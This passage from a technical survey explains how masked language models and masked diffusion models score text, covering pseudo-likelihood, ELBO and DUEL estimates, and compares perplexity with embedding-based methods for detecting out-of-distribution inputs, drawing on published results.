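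On 190 variants of one antibody, the approximation's rank correlation with exact PLL was between 0.85 and 0.94 for four models. A wider test on seven antibodies gave mostly similar values, but the correlation for one antibody model fell to 0.28 on a reconstructed ancestral sequence. McCarter and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, because the model had a pseudo-perplexity of only 1.16 on that sequence and its scores dropped steeply for nearly any change. They argue that exact PLL was the misleading score in this case, since a separate model of natural selection agreed better with the approximation.

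On logs, the method would save the most computation when thousands of lines share a template and are tokenised the same way. If a changed field had a different number of tokens, the positions would no longer match between lines. The method would also miss conflicts between the new token and its neighbours at every position except the changed one, so mismatched pairs would no longer be counted twice as described earlier.

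### Models built to score in one pass

The remaining option is to train a different kind of model from the start. *Fast and Accurate Deep Bidirectional Language Representations for Unsupervised Learning* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) presents a transformer that uses context on both sides of every token without repeated passes. It reranked candidate sentences over six times faster than a BERT-based model on CPUs, with competitive accuracy.

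*Pre-Training Transformers as Energy-Based Cloze Models* (Clark, Luong et al., 2020) introduced Electric, which gives each visible token a single energy value. A low energy means that the token is likely in its context, and the negative sum of the energies serves as the PLL. During training, a smaller network replaces about 15% of the tokens with plausible alternatives, and Electric learns to tell the originals from the replacements. The probabilities at a position are not guaranteed to sum to 1, although the training objective is lowest when they do. Checking this at one position would take a pass for every token in the vocabulary.

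They rescored the same recogniser's candidates, this time for LibriSpeech's test recordings.

| Model | Training text | Passes | Clear recordings | Harder recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | Wikipedia and books | One per token | 5.41 | 17.41 |
| Electric | Wikipedia and books | 1 | 5.65 | 17.42 |
| GPT-2 (small) | Web text | 1 | 5.64 | 17.60 |
| Two-tower model | Web text | 1 | 5.32 | 17.25 |
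| Electric | Web text | 1 | 5.18 | 16.93 |

With the same training text, Electric was 0.24 points worse than BERT on clear recordings and nearly matched it on harder ones. It also beat GPT-2 with the same number of passes when both were trained on similar web text. The two-tower model runs one transformer from left to right and another from right to left. Its probabilities sum to 1, so it computes its own PLL exactly without masks, but the two directions cannot interact until the last step, when the model combines them to make each prediction.

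Clark and colleagues wrote that Salazar and colleagues' single-pass BERT did considerably worse than ordinary language models. The published figures support this only for BERT with the masks simply left out. The network trained to score without masks had a word error rate of 4.61% on dev-clean, well below the small GPT-2's 5.39%, though GPT-2 had no extra training on the LibriSpeech text.

The table lists the methods for a text of T tokens.

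| Method | Forward passes | What it gives | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right log-likelihood | 1 | Exact log-likelihood | None |
| PLL or PLL-word-l2r | T | Exact value of that score | None |
| PLL-whole-word | One per word | Exact value of that score | None |
| PLL at K sampled positions | K | Unbiased estimate of PLL | None |
| Several masks in one pass | 1 or more | A different score, with less context | None |
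| Masks left out | 1 | Rough score, distorted by visible tokens | None |
| Formula p = 2u − 1 | 1 | Approximate PLL, with surprisal capped | None |
| Masked marginals | 1 | Comparison of two sequences of equal length | None |
| Stored predictions for near-copies | T for the original, 0 for each variant | Approximate PLL | None |
| Network trained to predict PLL | 1 | Approximate total only | One network, on computed PLLs |
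| One Fell Swoop | 1, plus small networks | Approximate masked probabilities | Small networks, on masked predictions |
| Two-tower model | 1 through each tower | Exact PLL of that model | Whole model |
| Electric | 1 | Unnormalised estimate of PLL | Whole model |

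## Likelihood from masked diffusion models

Electric and the two-tower model reduce the computation needed for PLL, but PLL is not the probability of a text. Masked diffusion models define such a probability, but it takes too much computation to calculate directly. Researchers therefore either bound it or fix the order in which the model fills in tokens, which makes an exact calculation possible.

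### Training at every masking rate

BERT learns to fill only small gaps, so it has no sound way to start writing a text from nothing. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA, a transformer with 8 billion parameters, on gaps of every size. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a masking rate t uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Hide each token of the text independently with probability t.
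3. Predict all the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides.
4. Adjust the network to raise the log-probabilities of the original tokens, with a weight of 1/t.

For a text of T tokens, this procedure makes every number of masked tokens from 0 to T equally likely. The network therefore trains on texts at every stage from fully masked to complete. To generate text, it starts with T masks, predicts all of them, keeps a few of the predictions and repeats until no masks remain. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes the random masking rate as the main difference from BERT's training.

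Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data*, proved that the ideal prediction for a masked token depends only on the visible tokens, so the network does not need the masking rate as an input. This prediction is the same kind of conditional probability that PLL uses, except that any number of other tokens can also be masked.

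The masked diffusion models listed by Kuleshov and colleagues include versions of LLaDA with up to 100 billion parameters and Nvidia's Nemotron Diffusion with up to 35 billion. Google's Gemma Diffusion, with 26 billion, belongs to a related family that replaces tokens with random ones instead of masks, so the formulas below do not apply to it unchanged.

### A probability summed over orders

A masked diffusion model that reveals one token at a time, choosing each position at random, can produce "disk check passed" in six orders. The table shows the probability of the three tokens along each order. The first row is the earlier left-to-right calculation, and the last step in each row uses the same probabilities as PLL. The other values are invented.

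| Order of revealing | First token | Second token | Third token | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| disk, check, passed | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| disk, passed, check | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| check, disk, passed | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.032 |
| check, passed, disk | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.030 |
| passed, disk, check | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| passed, check, disk | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.060 |

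Each of the six orders is equally likely, so the probability of the text is the average of the six products, 0.0562. The products would be equal if the conditionals were consistent with a single joint distribution. A trained masked model's conditionals need not be, so the probability it assigns to a text depends on all the orders.

The tokens in a 20-token text can be predicted in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Many of these orders share the same sets of visible tokens, so a calculation could reuse predictions, but it would still need about a million forward passes for 20 tokens and about 10¹⁵⁴ for 512.

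The result is also a probability only among texts of the same length, because the basic model fills a fixed number of positions. If a detector uses it to compare short log entries with long ones, the score won't reflect how common each length is. Kuleshov and colleagues describe the usual remedy, block diffusion, which generates blocks of tokens from left to right and uses diffusion within each block.

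### The ELBO as surprisal along a random order

The logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Applied to the orders, it gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

ln p(x) = ln [average over orders of p(x | order)] ≥ average over orders of ln p(x | order).

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its negative is the text's total surprisal, averaged over all the orders. For "disk check passed", the ELBO is −2.966 and the true log-likelihood is ln 0.0562 = −2.879. The two are equal only if every order gives the text the same probability.

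Researchers usually write the ELBO in the form that training uses:

ELBO(x) = average over t and random masks of (1/t) × [sum of ln p(xᵢ | visible tokens) over the hidden tokens].

At masking rate t, about a share t of the tokens contributes to the sum, and the factor 1/t scales it back up to the whole text. Ou and colleagues proved that this form equals the average over random orders. A simple way to see it is to sort the terms by the number of hidden tokens. Let sₘ be the average surprisal of a hidden token when m random tokens are hidden. Averaged over all masking rates, masks that hide m tokens have a total weight of 1/m, which turns the sum over their m hidden tokens into an average. Therefore

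−ELBO = s_T + … + s₂ + s₁.

Predicting tokens one at a time in a random order goes through the same stages. At the first step, all T tokens are hidden and the expected surprisal is s_T. At the next step it is s_T₋₁, and so on down to s₁. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models* (2025) takes the same view of training, treating the random times at which tokens become masked as an ordering of the text.

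For the example, the three stages come out as follows.

| Hidden tokens | Average surprisal of a hidden token |
|---|---|
| 3 | s₃ = 1.841 |
| 2 | s₂ = 0.846 |
| 1 | s₁ = 0.280 |
| Sum (−ELBO) | 2.966 |

### Where PLL fits

At the last step of a random order, only one token is hidden, and it is equally likely to be any of the T tokens. Its expected surprisal is therefore the average surprisal of a token given all the others:

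s₁ = −PLL / T, and so −PLL = T × s₁.

In the example, 0.280 is a third of 0.839, the negative PLL calculated earlier. The ELBO includes one term for each number of visible tokens, from 0 to T − 1. PLL uses only the last term, where the model has the most context, and multiplies it by T.

This explains PLL's behaviour in the language of 1,000 fixed pairs, where an exact model has these values.

| Text | s₂ | s₁ | −ELBO = s₂ + s₁ | −PLL = 2 × s₁ |
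|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pair | 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Rare pair | 13.8 | 0 | 13.8 | 0 |
| Mismatched pair | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 | 27.6 |

A rare pair has high surprisal only while both tokens are hidden, a stage that the ELBO includes and PLL omits. Because the conditionals in this language are exact, the ELBO equals the log-likelihood, and the average difference between −ELBO and −PLL is the dual total correlation.

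All three scores add up surprisals of single tokens. They differ in which other tokens the model can see.

| Score | Tokens visible for each prediction | Weight of each amount of context |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right log-likelihood | Those before the target | Each amount once, along one order |
| ELBO | Random sets of every size | Each amount once, averaged over all orders |
| PLL | All the others | Only the largest amount, T times |

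### Estimating the ELBO

An exact ELBO needs a prediction from every possible set of visible tokens, so in practice researchers sample. Nie and colleagues give this procedure for LLaDA:

1. Draw a number l uniformly from 1 to T.
2. Hide exactly l tokens, chosen at random.
3. Run the network once and add up the log-probabilities of the l hidden tokens.
4. Multiply the sum by T/l.
5. Repeat with new draws and average the results.

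If the text follows a prompt, the prompt stays visible and T counts only the tokens after it. Hiding exactly l tokens gives the same expected value as hiding each token with probability t, but with less noise. Nie and colleagues needed over 1,000 samples for stable results when they masked tokens independently, and 128 when they fixed the number of masks. A one-token answer needs only one sample, since l can only be 1.

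For "disk check passed", one sample might hide "disk" and "passed". Their probabilities given "check" are 0.40 and 0.50, so their logarithms sum to −1.609, and multiplying by 3/2 gives −2.414. A sample that hides only "check" gives 3 × ln 0.90 = −0.316, which is so high because it is also an estimate of PLL from one position. A sample that hides everything gives −5.521. The average of the three is −2.750, and the exact value is −2.966.

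Even 128 samples may be too few for some uses. In *DUEL*, Turok and colleagues used LLaDA's ELBO to pick the most likely of five answers to reading-comprehension questions from a law-school admission test. With one sample, accuracy was 19.0%, about the same as guessing. It rose to 43.9% with 32 samples, 52.0% with 64 and 55.4% with 128, and might have kept rising with more.

*Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* also reports that reducing this noise takes considerable computation. *DiffScore* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate to evaluate text, averaging over K random masking rates.

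Another way to estimate the ELBO is to score the tokens one at a time in a random order, which covers every amount of context. *Esoteric Language Models* (Sahoo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with averaging ten samples at random masking rates, using 100 trials on one web text. The ten-sample averages had a standard deviation of 0.56 nats per token, enough to change perplexity by a factor of 1.75, while single random orders had a standard deviation of only 0.03. But an ordinary masked model needs 1,024 passes to score a 1,024-token text in one order. Averaging that many samples at random masking rates would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.055, so most of the improvement comes from the extra computation.

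### A fixed rule leaves one order

Besides being noisy, the ELBO bounds the likelihood of a model that reveals positions at random, which is not how the main open models generate text. LLaDA's base version solved 52.3% of a set of school mathematics problems when it revealed positions at random and 64.7% when it kept its most confident predictions first.

*DUEL* scores a text under the rule that the model uses to choose which positions to fill in next. The rule must be deterministic, meaning that the same visible tokens always lead to the same choice. It sets only the positions, and the model still samples the tokens from its predictions.

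Such a rule leaves exactly one order in which the model can produce a given text. Suppose there were two, and look at the first step where they differ. Up to that step both orders have revealed the same tokens, so the rule must choose the same position in both, which contradicts the assumption. Every other order has probability zero, and the sum over orders shrinks to a single term. Turok and colleagues compute it by replaying generation with the true text:

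1. Start with every token hidden and a total of 0.
2. Run the network on the current text.
3. Apply the rule to the predictions to choose the next position.
4. Add the log-probability of the true token at that position to the total.
5. Reveal the true token, and return to step 2 until nothing is hidden.

This example applies the procedure to "the disk is full", with one token per word and invented probabilities. The rule is to choose the position whose most likely token has the highest probability.

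| Visible text | Favourite token at each hidden position | Position chosen | True token and its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| _ _ _ _ | the 0.40, system 0.05, is 0.30, down 0.10 | 1 | the, 0.40 |
| the _ _ _ | system 0.15, is 0.45, down 0.12 | 3 | is, 0.45 |
| the _ is _ | system 0.20, down 0.25 | 4 | full, 0.04 |
| the _ is full | disk 0.50 | 2 | disk, 0.50 |

The product is 0.0036, which gives a log-likelihood of −5.63 and a perplexity of 4.08. In the third step, the rule picks the last position because of the probability the model gives "down" there, but the score uses the probability of the true token, "full". The order also depends on the text. If the third word were "was", the model might be more confident about the second position than the fourth at the next step.

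Scoring a text of T tokens takes at most T passes, and fewer if the rule reveals several tokens at once. Unlike pseudo-likelihoods, the probabilities of all texts of a given length sum to 1.

### The value belongs to the model and the rule

The likelihood is exact only for a given network and rule. Suppose the same network scores the sentence from left to right and assigns "disk", "is" and "full" probabilities of 0.03, 0.50 and 0.30 given the words before them. A third rule reveals the two positions with the most confident predictions at each step. It starts with "the" and "is", then reveals "disk" and "full" together, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.04.

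| Rule | Order | Passes | Probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident position | the, is, full, disk | 4 | 0.0036 | 4.08 |
| Left to right | the, disk, is, full | 4 | 0.0018 | 4.85 |
| Two most confident positions | the and is, then disk and full | 2 | 0.00024 | 8.03 |

All three probabilities are exact. The third is much lower because the model draws "disk" and "full" independently, so neither helps to predict the other. An engineer who reveals more tokens per step to save time therefore scores with a different, usually worse, distribution.

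The effect is large in real models. When Turok and colleagues scored a sample of web text with MDLM, a masked diffusion model with 110 million parameters, perplexity rose from 22.78 with one token per step to 116.64 with four. The best rule can also change with the number of tokens per step. For a block diffusion model with blocks of 16 tokens, the left-to-right rule had the lowest perplexity of three rules, 21.46, with one token per step. With eight tokens per step it had the highest, 240.27, compared with 141.31 for a rule based on the gap between the two most likely tokens at each position.

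An engineer must therefore use the same rule for the normal data that sets a detector's threshold and for the inputs under test. DUEL also does not cover rules that pick positions at random or methods that hide revealed tokens again to correct mistakes.

Scoring a text with DUEL takes about as long as generating it. On texts of 1,024 tokens, scoring with MDLM took 11.2 seconds per text on one processor, 1,328 times as long as a single-sample ELBO estimate. Unlike PLL, DUEL with a confidence rule cannot run the passes for one text in parallel, because each pass determines which token to reveal next, but a program can still process several texts at once. For short texts, DUEL can be faster than an ELBO estimate that uses many samples. In Turok and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, where answers averaged 18 to 29 tokens, DUEL was 1.2 to 4.5 times faster than the ELBO with 128 samples.

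### Averaging many orders

Sahoo and colleagues estimate the likelihood under random orders instead of choosing one order. They draw K orders, average the probabilities of the text along them, and take the logarithm at the end:

estimate = ln [ (p(x | order 1) + … + p(x | order K)) / K ].

With K = 1, the expected value is the ELBO. It rises toward the true log-likelihood as K increases. For "disk check passed", it rises from −2.966 to −2.879.

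Averaging over 1,000 random orders lowered the estimate of MDLM's perplexity on short news sentences from an upper bound of 31.78 to 26.82, a difference of 0.17 nats per token. Each text was 128 tokens long, so scoring it took 128,000 passes. DUEL gives 29.03 on the same collection, but it measures a different distribution, which uses the single order that the confidence rule picks. The average over random orders fits this collection better.

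*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* describes the ELBO as a tight substitute for the exact likelihood. The news result is evidence that this is not true in general. Sahoo and colleagues found a smaller difference for their own model on texts of 1,024 tokens, where perplexity fell only from 30.06 to 29.31. However, 1,000 orders are a tiny sample of the possible orders for such a long text, and the likelihood estimate would rise with more.

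Their own model needs only one pass per order. It arranges the tokens in the order they are revealed and uses a causal mask, so each prediction depends only on tokens revealed earlier. After the same number of training steps on web text, its perplexity was 29.31, worse than MDLM's bound of 25.19. Sahoo and colleagues attributed the gap to the causal mask on the visible tokens, because a version without it matched MDLM.

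Karami and Ghodsi (2026), in *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models*, also compute all the predictions for a given order in one pass, using an attention pattern that blocks information from tokens not yet revealed. Both designs require training a new model, whereas DUEL works with an existing one.

### The gap to left-to-right models

Turok and colleagues compared MDLM with a left-to-right model of the same size, trained on the same data with the same compute. For DUEL, they divided each text into blocks of four tokens, processed the blocks from left to right, and within each block first revealed the position where the model was most confident. The table gives perplexities.

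| Test text | Left to right | MDLM, ELBO | MDLM, DUEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText (web pages) | 17.54 | at most 22.98 | 21.86 |
| One Billion Words (news sentences) | 22.83 | at most 31.78 | 29.03 |
| AG News | 52.11 | at most 62.78 | 59.81 |
| Lambada (passages from novels) | 52.13 | at most 48.29 | 48.42 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 48.59 | at most 43.64 | 41.96 |

In the first two rows, the models had trained on the collection being tested. In the last three, they had trained only on OpenWebText. DUEL removes about a fifth of the gap on OpenWebText and nearly a third on One Billion Words, so most of the gap remains. On Lambada, the DUEL perplexity is slightly above the ELBO's limit, which is possible because the ELBO bounds the likelihood under random orders, not under other rules.

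Small changes in perplexity can correspond to large differences in training compute, because loss (the average surprisal on held-out text) falls slowly as compute increases. Earlier work had estimated that a masked diffusion model needs about 16 times as much compute as a left-to-right model to reach the same loss. Turok and colleagues rescored the same trained models, which had 19 million to about 1 billion parameters. At the largest training budget, the loss was 2.436 for left-to-right models and 2.897 for diffusion models scored by the ELBO. Scoring with DUEL lowered the diffusion loss by about 0.07, to 2.825, which cut the estimated compute gap by about two fifths, from 15.9 to 9.4 times.

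LLaDA also chose answers more accurately with DUEL, by an average of 4.2 percentage points across six tests. The largest gain was 9.7 points, on the law-school reading questions, where accuracy rose from 55.4% to 65.1%.

These gains and the compute comparison come from the left-to-right rule, although Turok and colleagues present DUEL as a way to score models under the rules they use in practice. With a confidence rule, which is closer to how LLaDA generates text, the average accuracy gain was 2.5 points. Part of the improvement therefore comes from a better scoring order, not only from replacing a bound with an exact value.

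None of these experiments tests OOD detection. A multiple-choice test compares answers to the same question, so it has the same limitation as BLiMP's sentence pairs. Turok and colleagues report that the left-to-right rule raises AUROC from 0.597 to 0.644, but this AUROC measures how well LLaDA's confidence in an answer separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

A model that fits unfamiliar text better is not necessarily better at detecting it. From OpenWebText to PubMed, perplexity rises by a factor of 2.8 for the left-to-right model and 1.9 for MDLM with DUEL. The left-to-right model's perplexity rises proportionally more on all seven collections that the models were not trained on, which might make those texts easier for it to flag. But these averages do not show how much the scores of individual familiar and unfamiliar texts overlap.

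## How well left-to-right perplexity detects unusual text

The OLMo result mentioned earlier supports using perplexity as a detector because it links high perplexity to text that is rare in the training data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* altered a set of simple true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, odd word order or translation into French or Spanish. For each version of the set, it compared OLMo's average perplexity with how often the statements' six-token sequences occur in the training corpus. The correlation across twelve versions was −0.69, so versions with rarer sequences usually had higher perplexity.

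This is a correlation between averages, but a detector has to classify each text separately. Even for the averages, the counts account for only about half the variation. Perplexity also reflects wording more than meaning. Negating the statements reversed their truth but left the average perplexity unchanged.

### New styles and new topics

In 2021, Arora and colleagues compared perplexity with a classifier's confidence on 14 pairs of normal and unusual datasets. For each pair, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on the normal texts and used its perplexity as the score. They also trained RoBERTa to classify the normal texts and treated low confidence in its top class as a sign of an unusual input. Both models had a little over 100 million parameters, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

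The table gives AUROC. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, IMDB contains longer film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. SNLI, MNLI and RTE contain pairs of sentences, and the classifier predicts whether one follows from the other. In the last two rows, the unusual texts come from the same source as the normal ones but belong to classes absent from the models' training data.

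| Normal texts | Unusual texts | Shift | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | Background | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | Background | 0.969 | 0.826 |
| IMDB | Yelp | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | Background | 0.989 | 0.859 |
| Yelp | IMDB | Background | 0.866 | 0.618 |
| SNLI | RTE | Background | 0.946 | 0.787 |
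| SNLI | MNLI | Background | 0.967 | 0.756 |
| RTE | SNLI | Background | 0.812 | 0.451 |
| RTE | MNLI | Background | 0.814 | 0.555 |
| MNLI | SNLI | Background | 0.757 | 0.561 |
| MNLI | RTE | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 |
| News, five topics | News, other topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Wikipedia, four classes | Wikipedia, other classes | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |

Perplexity did better than confidence on 11 of the 12 background shifts, with an average AUROC of 0.88 against 0.67. It did worse on both semantic shifts. On news stories about unfamiliar topics, its AUROC was 0.602, not far above guessing.

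Some of the highest scores may be due in large part to differences in format. IMDB and SST-2 are both about films but differ greatly in length, and every pair that includes SST-2 has an AUROC of at least 0.969. IMDB and Yelp both contain full reviews, so the two pairs that combine them are a better test of a change in subject. Perplexity reached 0.779 and 0.866 on those pairs. The score also depends on which dataset is treated as normal. MNLI was easy to detect when SNLI was the normal data (0.967), but SNLI was much harder to detect when MNLI was (0.757). MNLI draws on many genres, so a model trained on it probably assigns high likelihood to a wider range of text.

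Arora and colleagues estimated how well a detector could do by training a simple classifier on labelled examples of both the normal and the unusual texts. The classifier used only word counts and scored at least 0.967 on every background shift. Word choice therefore distinguished the texts well, and perplexity missed part of this evidence on several pairs. On the news topics, the classifier scored only 0.720, lower than the score from RoBERTa's confidence, so that pair is hard for word counts too.

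Perplexity's advantage on background shifts also depended on the size of the competing classifier. A RoBERTa classifier with 355 million parameters closed much of the gap with perplexity on the IMDB and Yelp pair, perhaps because it had learned more about the style of its training texts. Larger models made little difference on the news topics.

### Repetition lowers perplexity

Arora and colleagues also tested sentence pairs that other researchers had designed to expose weaknesses in classifiers. The normal data was MNLI.

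| Unusual sentence pairs | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Built from a few fixed templates | 0.983 | 0.550 |
| One word misspelled | 0.439 | 0.577 |
| "and false is not true" added | 0.445 | 0.605 |
| "and true is true" added once | 0.424 | 0.617 |
| "and true is true" added five times | 0.196 | 0.516 |
| Reasoning about numbers | 0.275 | 0.758 |
| One word replaced by its opposite | 0.045 | 0.553 |

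Perplexity detected the templates almost perfectly, but in every other row its AUROC was below 0.5, so the unusual pairs tended to have lower perplexity than the normal ones. The three lowest values come from repetition. When the second sentence copies the first except for one word, a left-to-right model can predict nearly all of it.

A repeated phrase lowers perplexity, just as the predictable padding described earlier does. Suppose a sentence pair has 20 tokens with an average surprisal of 3, which gives a perplexity of about 20. Someone then adds a four-token phrase five times. Each token has a surprisal of 4 in the first copy but only 0.1 in the later copies, because the repetition makes them predictable. The total surprisal rises from 60 to 77.6 while the number of tokens doubles, so the perplexity falls to exp(77.6/40) ≈ 7.

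An engineer could add a second threshold to flag texts with unusually low perplexity. Both thresholds can be set using held-out normal data, and the lower one would catch most of the pairs in the last row. It would also add false alarms, and an attacker who knew both values could add just enough repetition to keep a text's perplexity between them.

### The perplexity of an output

Some studies that report on perplexity as a detector measure the perplexity of what a model writes, not of what it reads. A summariser or translator of the usual design gives probabilities for an output y given an input x, and none for the input itself. The average therefore runs over the output's tokens, with the input as context:

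output perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × sum of ln p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) ).

Here T is the length of the output, so the formula measures how likely the model's output was. A model can respond to a strange input with a high-probability stock phrase, and text generation favours likely phrases.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a summariser on BBC news articles. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". The output perplexities for BBC articles and articles from other sources overlapped heavily, and those for a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles were lower than those for the BBC articles. The overlap was even greater for an English–French translation model.

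Hofmann and colleagues later repeated both experiments with models of the same design. The table gives the AUROC of output perplexity in each study.

| Task | Unusual inputs | Ren and colleagues | Hofmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.417 |
| Summarising | Articles from 38 publishers | 0.665 | 0.529 |
| Summarising | Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.826 |
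| Summarising | Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.779 |
| Translating | Legal text | 0.392 | 0.451 |
| Translating | Medical text | 0.363 | 0.731 |
| Translating | Computing text | 0.343 | 0.913 |
| Translating | Film subtitles | 0.359 | 0.913 |

The two studies agree that, in summarisation, output perplexity detects stories and dialogues but not news from another publisher. They disagree on translation. Hofmann and colleagues found output perplexity competitive with other methods there, and argue that uncertainty about the output is more informative about the input in translation because a source sentence leaves a translator few choices, while a summariser has many good options even for a normal article. That argument does not explain why Ren and colleagues got AUROCs below 0.4 on the same kinds of text. Ren and colleagues trained their model for 2 million steps, and the later study trained its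 model for 100,000. This difference may matter, but neither study tests it. Until someone does, a good result for output perplexity on one translation model is weak evidence about another.

Output perplexity is more useful for judging the quality of the output. Ren and colleagues found that it picked out good summaries and translations reasonably well when the inputs were normal, but that combining it with a separate out-of-distribution score worked much better when the inputs had shifted.

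### Distances between internal representations

The main rivals to perplexity use a model's embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. One of them, the Mahalanobis distance, works in three steps:

1. Average the embeddings of all the tokens in a text to get one vector z.
2. Do this for many normal texts, and compute the mean μ of the resulting vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction.
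3. Score a new text by (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal texts vary little. A text 3 units from the mean in some direction scores 9 if normal texts have a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, and 1 if the standard deviation is 3.

The averaging in step 1 can hide an anomaly. Hofmann and colleagues give an artificial example in which each text has two tokens and each token is represented by two numbers. Normal texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unusual texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Every text averages to about (0, 0), so the distance cannot separate normal texts from unusual ones.

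The paper's own method, AP-OOD, learns several direction vectors from normal texts. For each vector, it averages the tokens' similarities to that vector, giving more weight to the most similar tokens. For example, suppose the two tokens in a normal text have similarities of 2 and −2 to the vector (1, 1). Softmax gives them weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so the weighted average is 1.93. If both similarities in an unusual text are 0, the average is 0. The score is the sum, over all vectors, of the squared differences between a text's averages and the values for normal texts. With equal weights for all tokens and enough direction vectors, the score reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

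Hofmann and colleagues compared these methods with input perplexity on Pythia-160M, a small left-to-right model. The normal data was the Pile, the broad collection of text used to train the model. These are the AUROCs.

| Unusual texts | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | 0.651 | 0.353 | 0.880 |
| Companies' annual reports | 0.483 | 0.547 | 0.681 |
| Articles on long COVID | 0.895 | 0.755 | 0.918 |
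| Clinical records | 0.859 | 0.757 | 0.864 |
| Tweets | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| Mean | 0.776 | 0.678 | 0.867 |

Perplexity beat the Mahalanobis distance on every collection except the annual reports, where perplexity did no better than guessing. Annual reports are full of standard phrases, which may make them easy to predict even for a model that has seen few of them. AP-OOD had the best mean, mostly because of its results on 4chan posts and annual reports. On clinical records and tweets, it did about as well as perplexity.

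When the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal texts, perplexity does better than AP-OOD on the 4chan posts, wrongly accepting 73% of them compared with 88%, even though AP-OOD has a much higher AUROC. On the long-COVID articles, perplexity wrongly accepts 69% and AP-OOD only 40%. Averaged over the five collections, the figures are 59% for perplexity and 56% for AP-OOD, a much smaller difference than one would expect from the AUROCs. Engineers who can tolerate few false alarms should therefore compare detectors at the threshold they intend to use.

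Pythia-160M is tiny by current standards, and embeddings may become more useful in larger models. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) found that embedding-based detectors improved with the quality of the representations. The differences between local and global detectors disappeared as the representations scaled up. The Mahalanobis distance's weak results on Pythia may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on a large model.

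### Why a ratio should work better

A text can have high perplexity because it does not belong with the normal data, or because it contains something that no model could predict, such as a random serial number. A second probability can help tell these cases apart.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, identifies the best score when both distributions are known. For any given false-alarm rate, the detector that catches the most unusual inputs is the one that flags the highest values of

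likelihood ratio = p_out(x) / p_in(x),

where p_in is the distribution of normal inputs and p_out that of unusual ones. The false-alarm rate works like a budget. Flagging a particular text costs its share of normal inputs and gains its share of unusual ones, so the best use of the budget starts with the texts that offer the most gain for their cost.

Suppose one log line makes up 1% of normal entries and 0.1% of an intruder's entries, while a second makes up 2% of normal entries and 60% of the intruder's. All remaining lines are more common than these two among normal entries, and the engineer accepts false alarms on 2% of normal entries. A detector that uses only p_in, a line's probability among normal entries, flags the first line because it is the rarest. That accounts for half the allowed false alarms, so the detector can flag only half the occurrences of the second line, and it catches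 30.1% of the intruder's entries. A detector that uses the ratio of a line's probability among the intruder's entries to p_in flags every occurrence of the second line instead and catches 60%. The first detector already uses the exact p_in, so a better language model would not improve it.

Nobody knows p_out in advance, so each practical version of the ratio replaces it with a proxy. The lemma guarantees the best result only if the proxy is right. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) points out that using likelihood alone is also a choice of proxy. This proxy treats every possible text as equally likely among the unusual inputs, so it suits an operator who expects random typing.

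### A background model

A laboratory may train a classifier on known bacteria and then give it DNA sequences from bacteria that nobody has yet discovered. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) reproduced this situation by dividing bacterial classes according to when they were discovered. The researchers trained a left-to-right network on the earlier classes, with the four DNA letters as its tokens.

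The likelihood from this model was often misleading. Google's *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Machine Learning Models* (2019), the researchers' own summary, attributes this to background statistics, which are properties that sequences share across the whole population. To correct for them, the researchers trained a second model on copies of the normal sequences with random noise added. The noise disrupts the detailed patterns that identify particular bacteria more than it disrupts general properties such as the frequency of each letter.

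Using the earlier division of a text into semantic and background features, suppose both models give the background features the same probability. Subtracting the log-likelihoods then removes those features:

ln p_in(x) − ln p_background(x) = ln p_in(semantic features) − ln p_background(semantic features).

A low ratio marks a sequence as unusual. Google reports that the ratio significantly improved detection. Neither model needs examples of unusual inputs for training, but the engineer has to choose how much noise to add. If there is too little noise, the two models are nearly the same and the ratio carries little information. Too much noise makes the second model differ from the first on the background features, so those features no longer cancel in the ratio.

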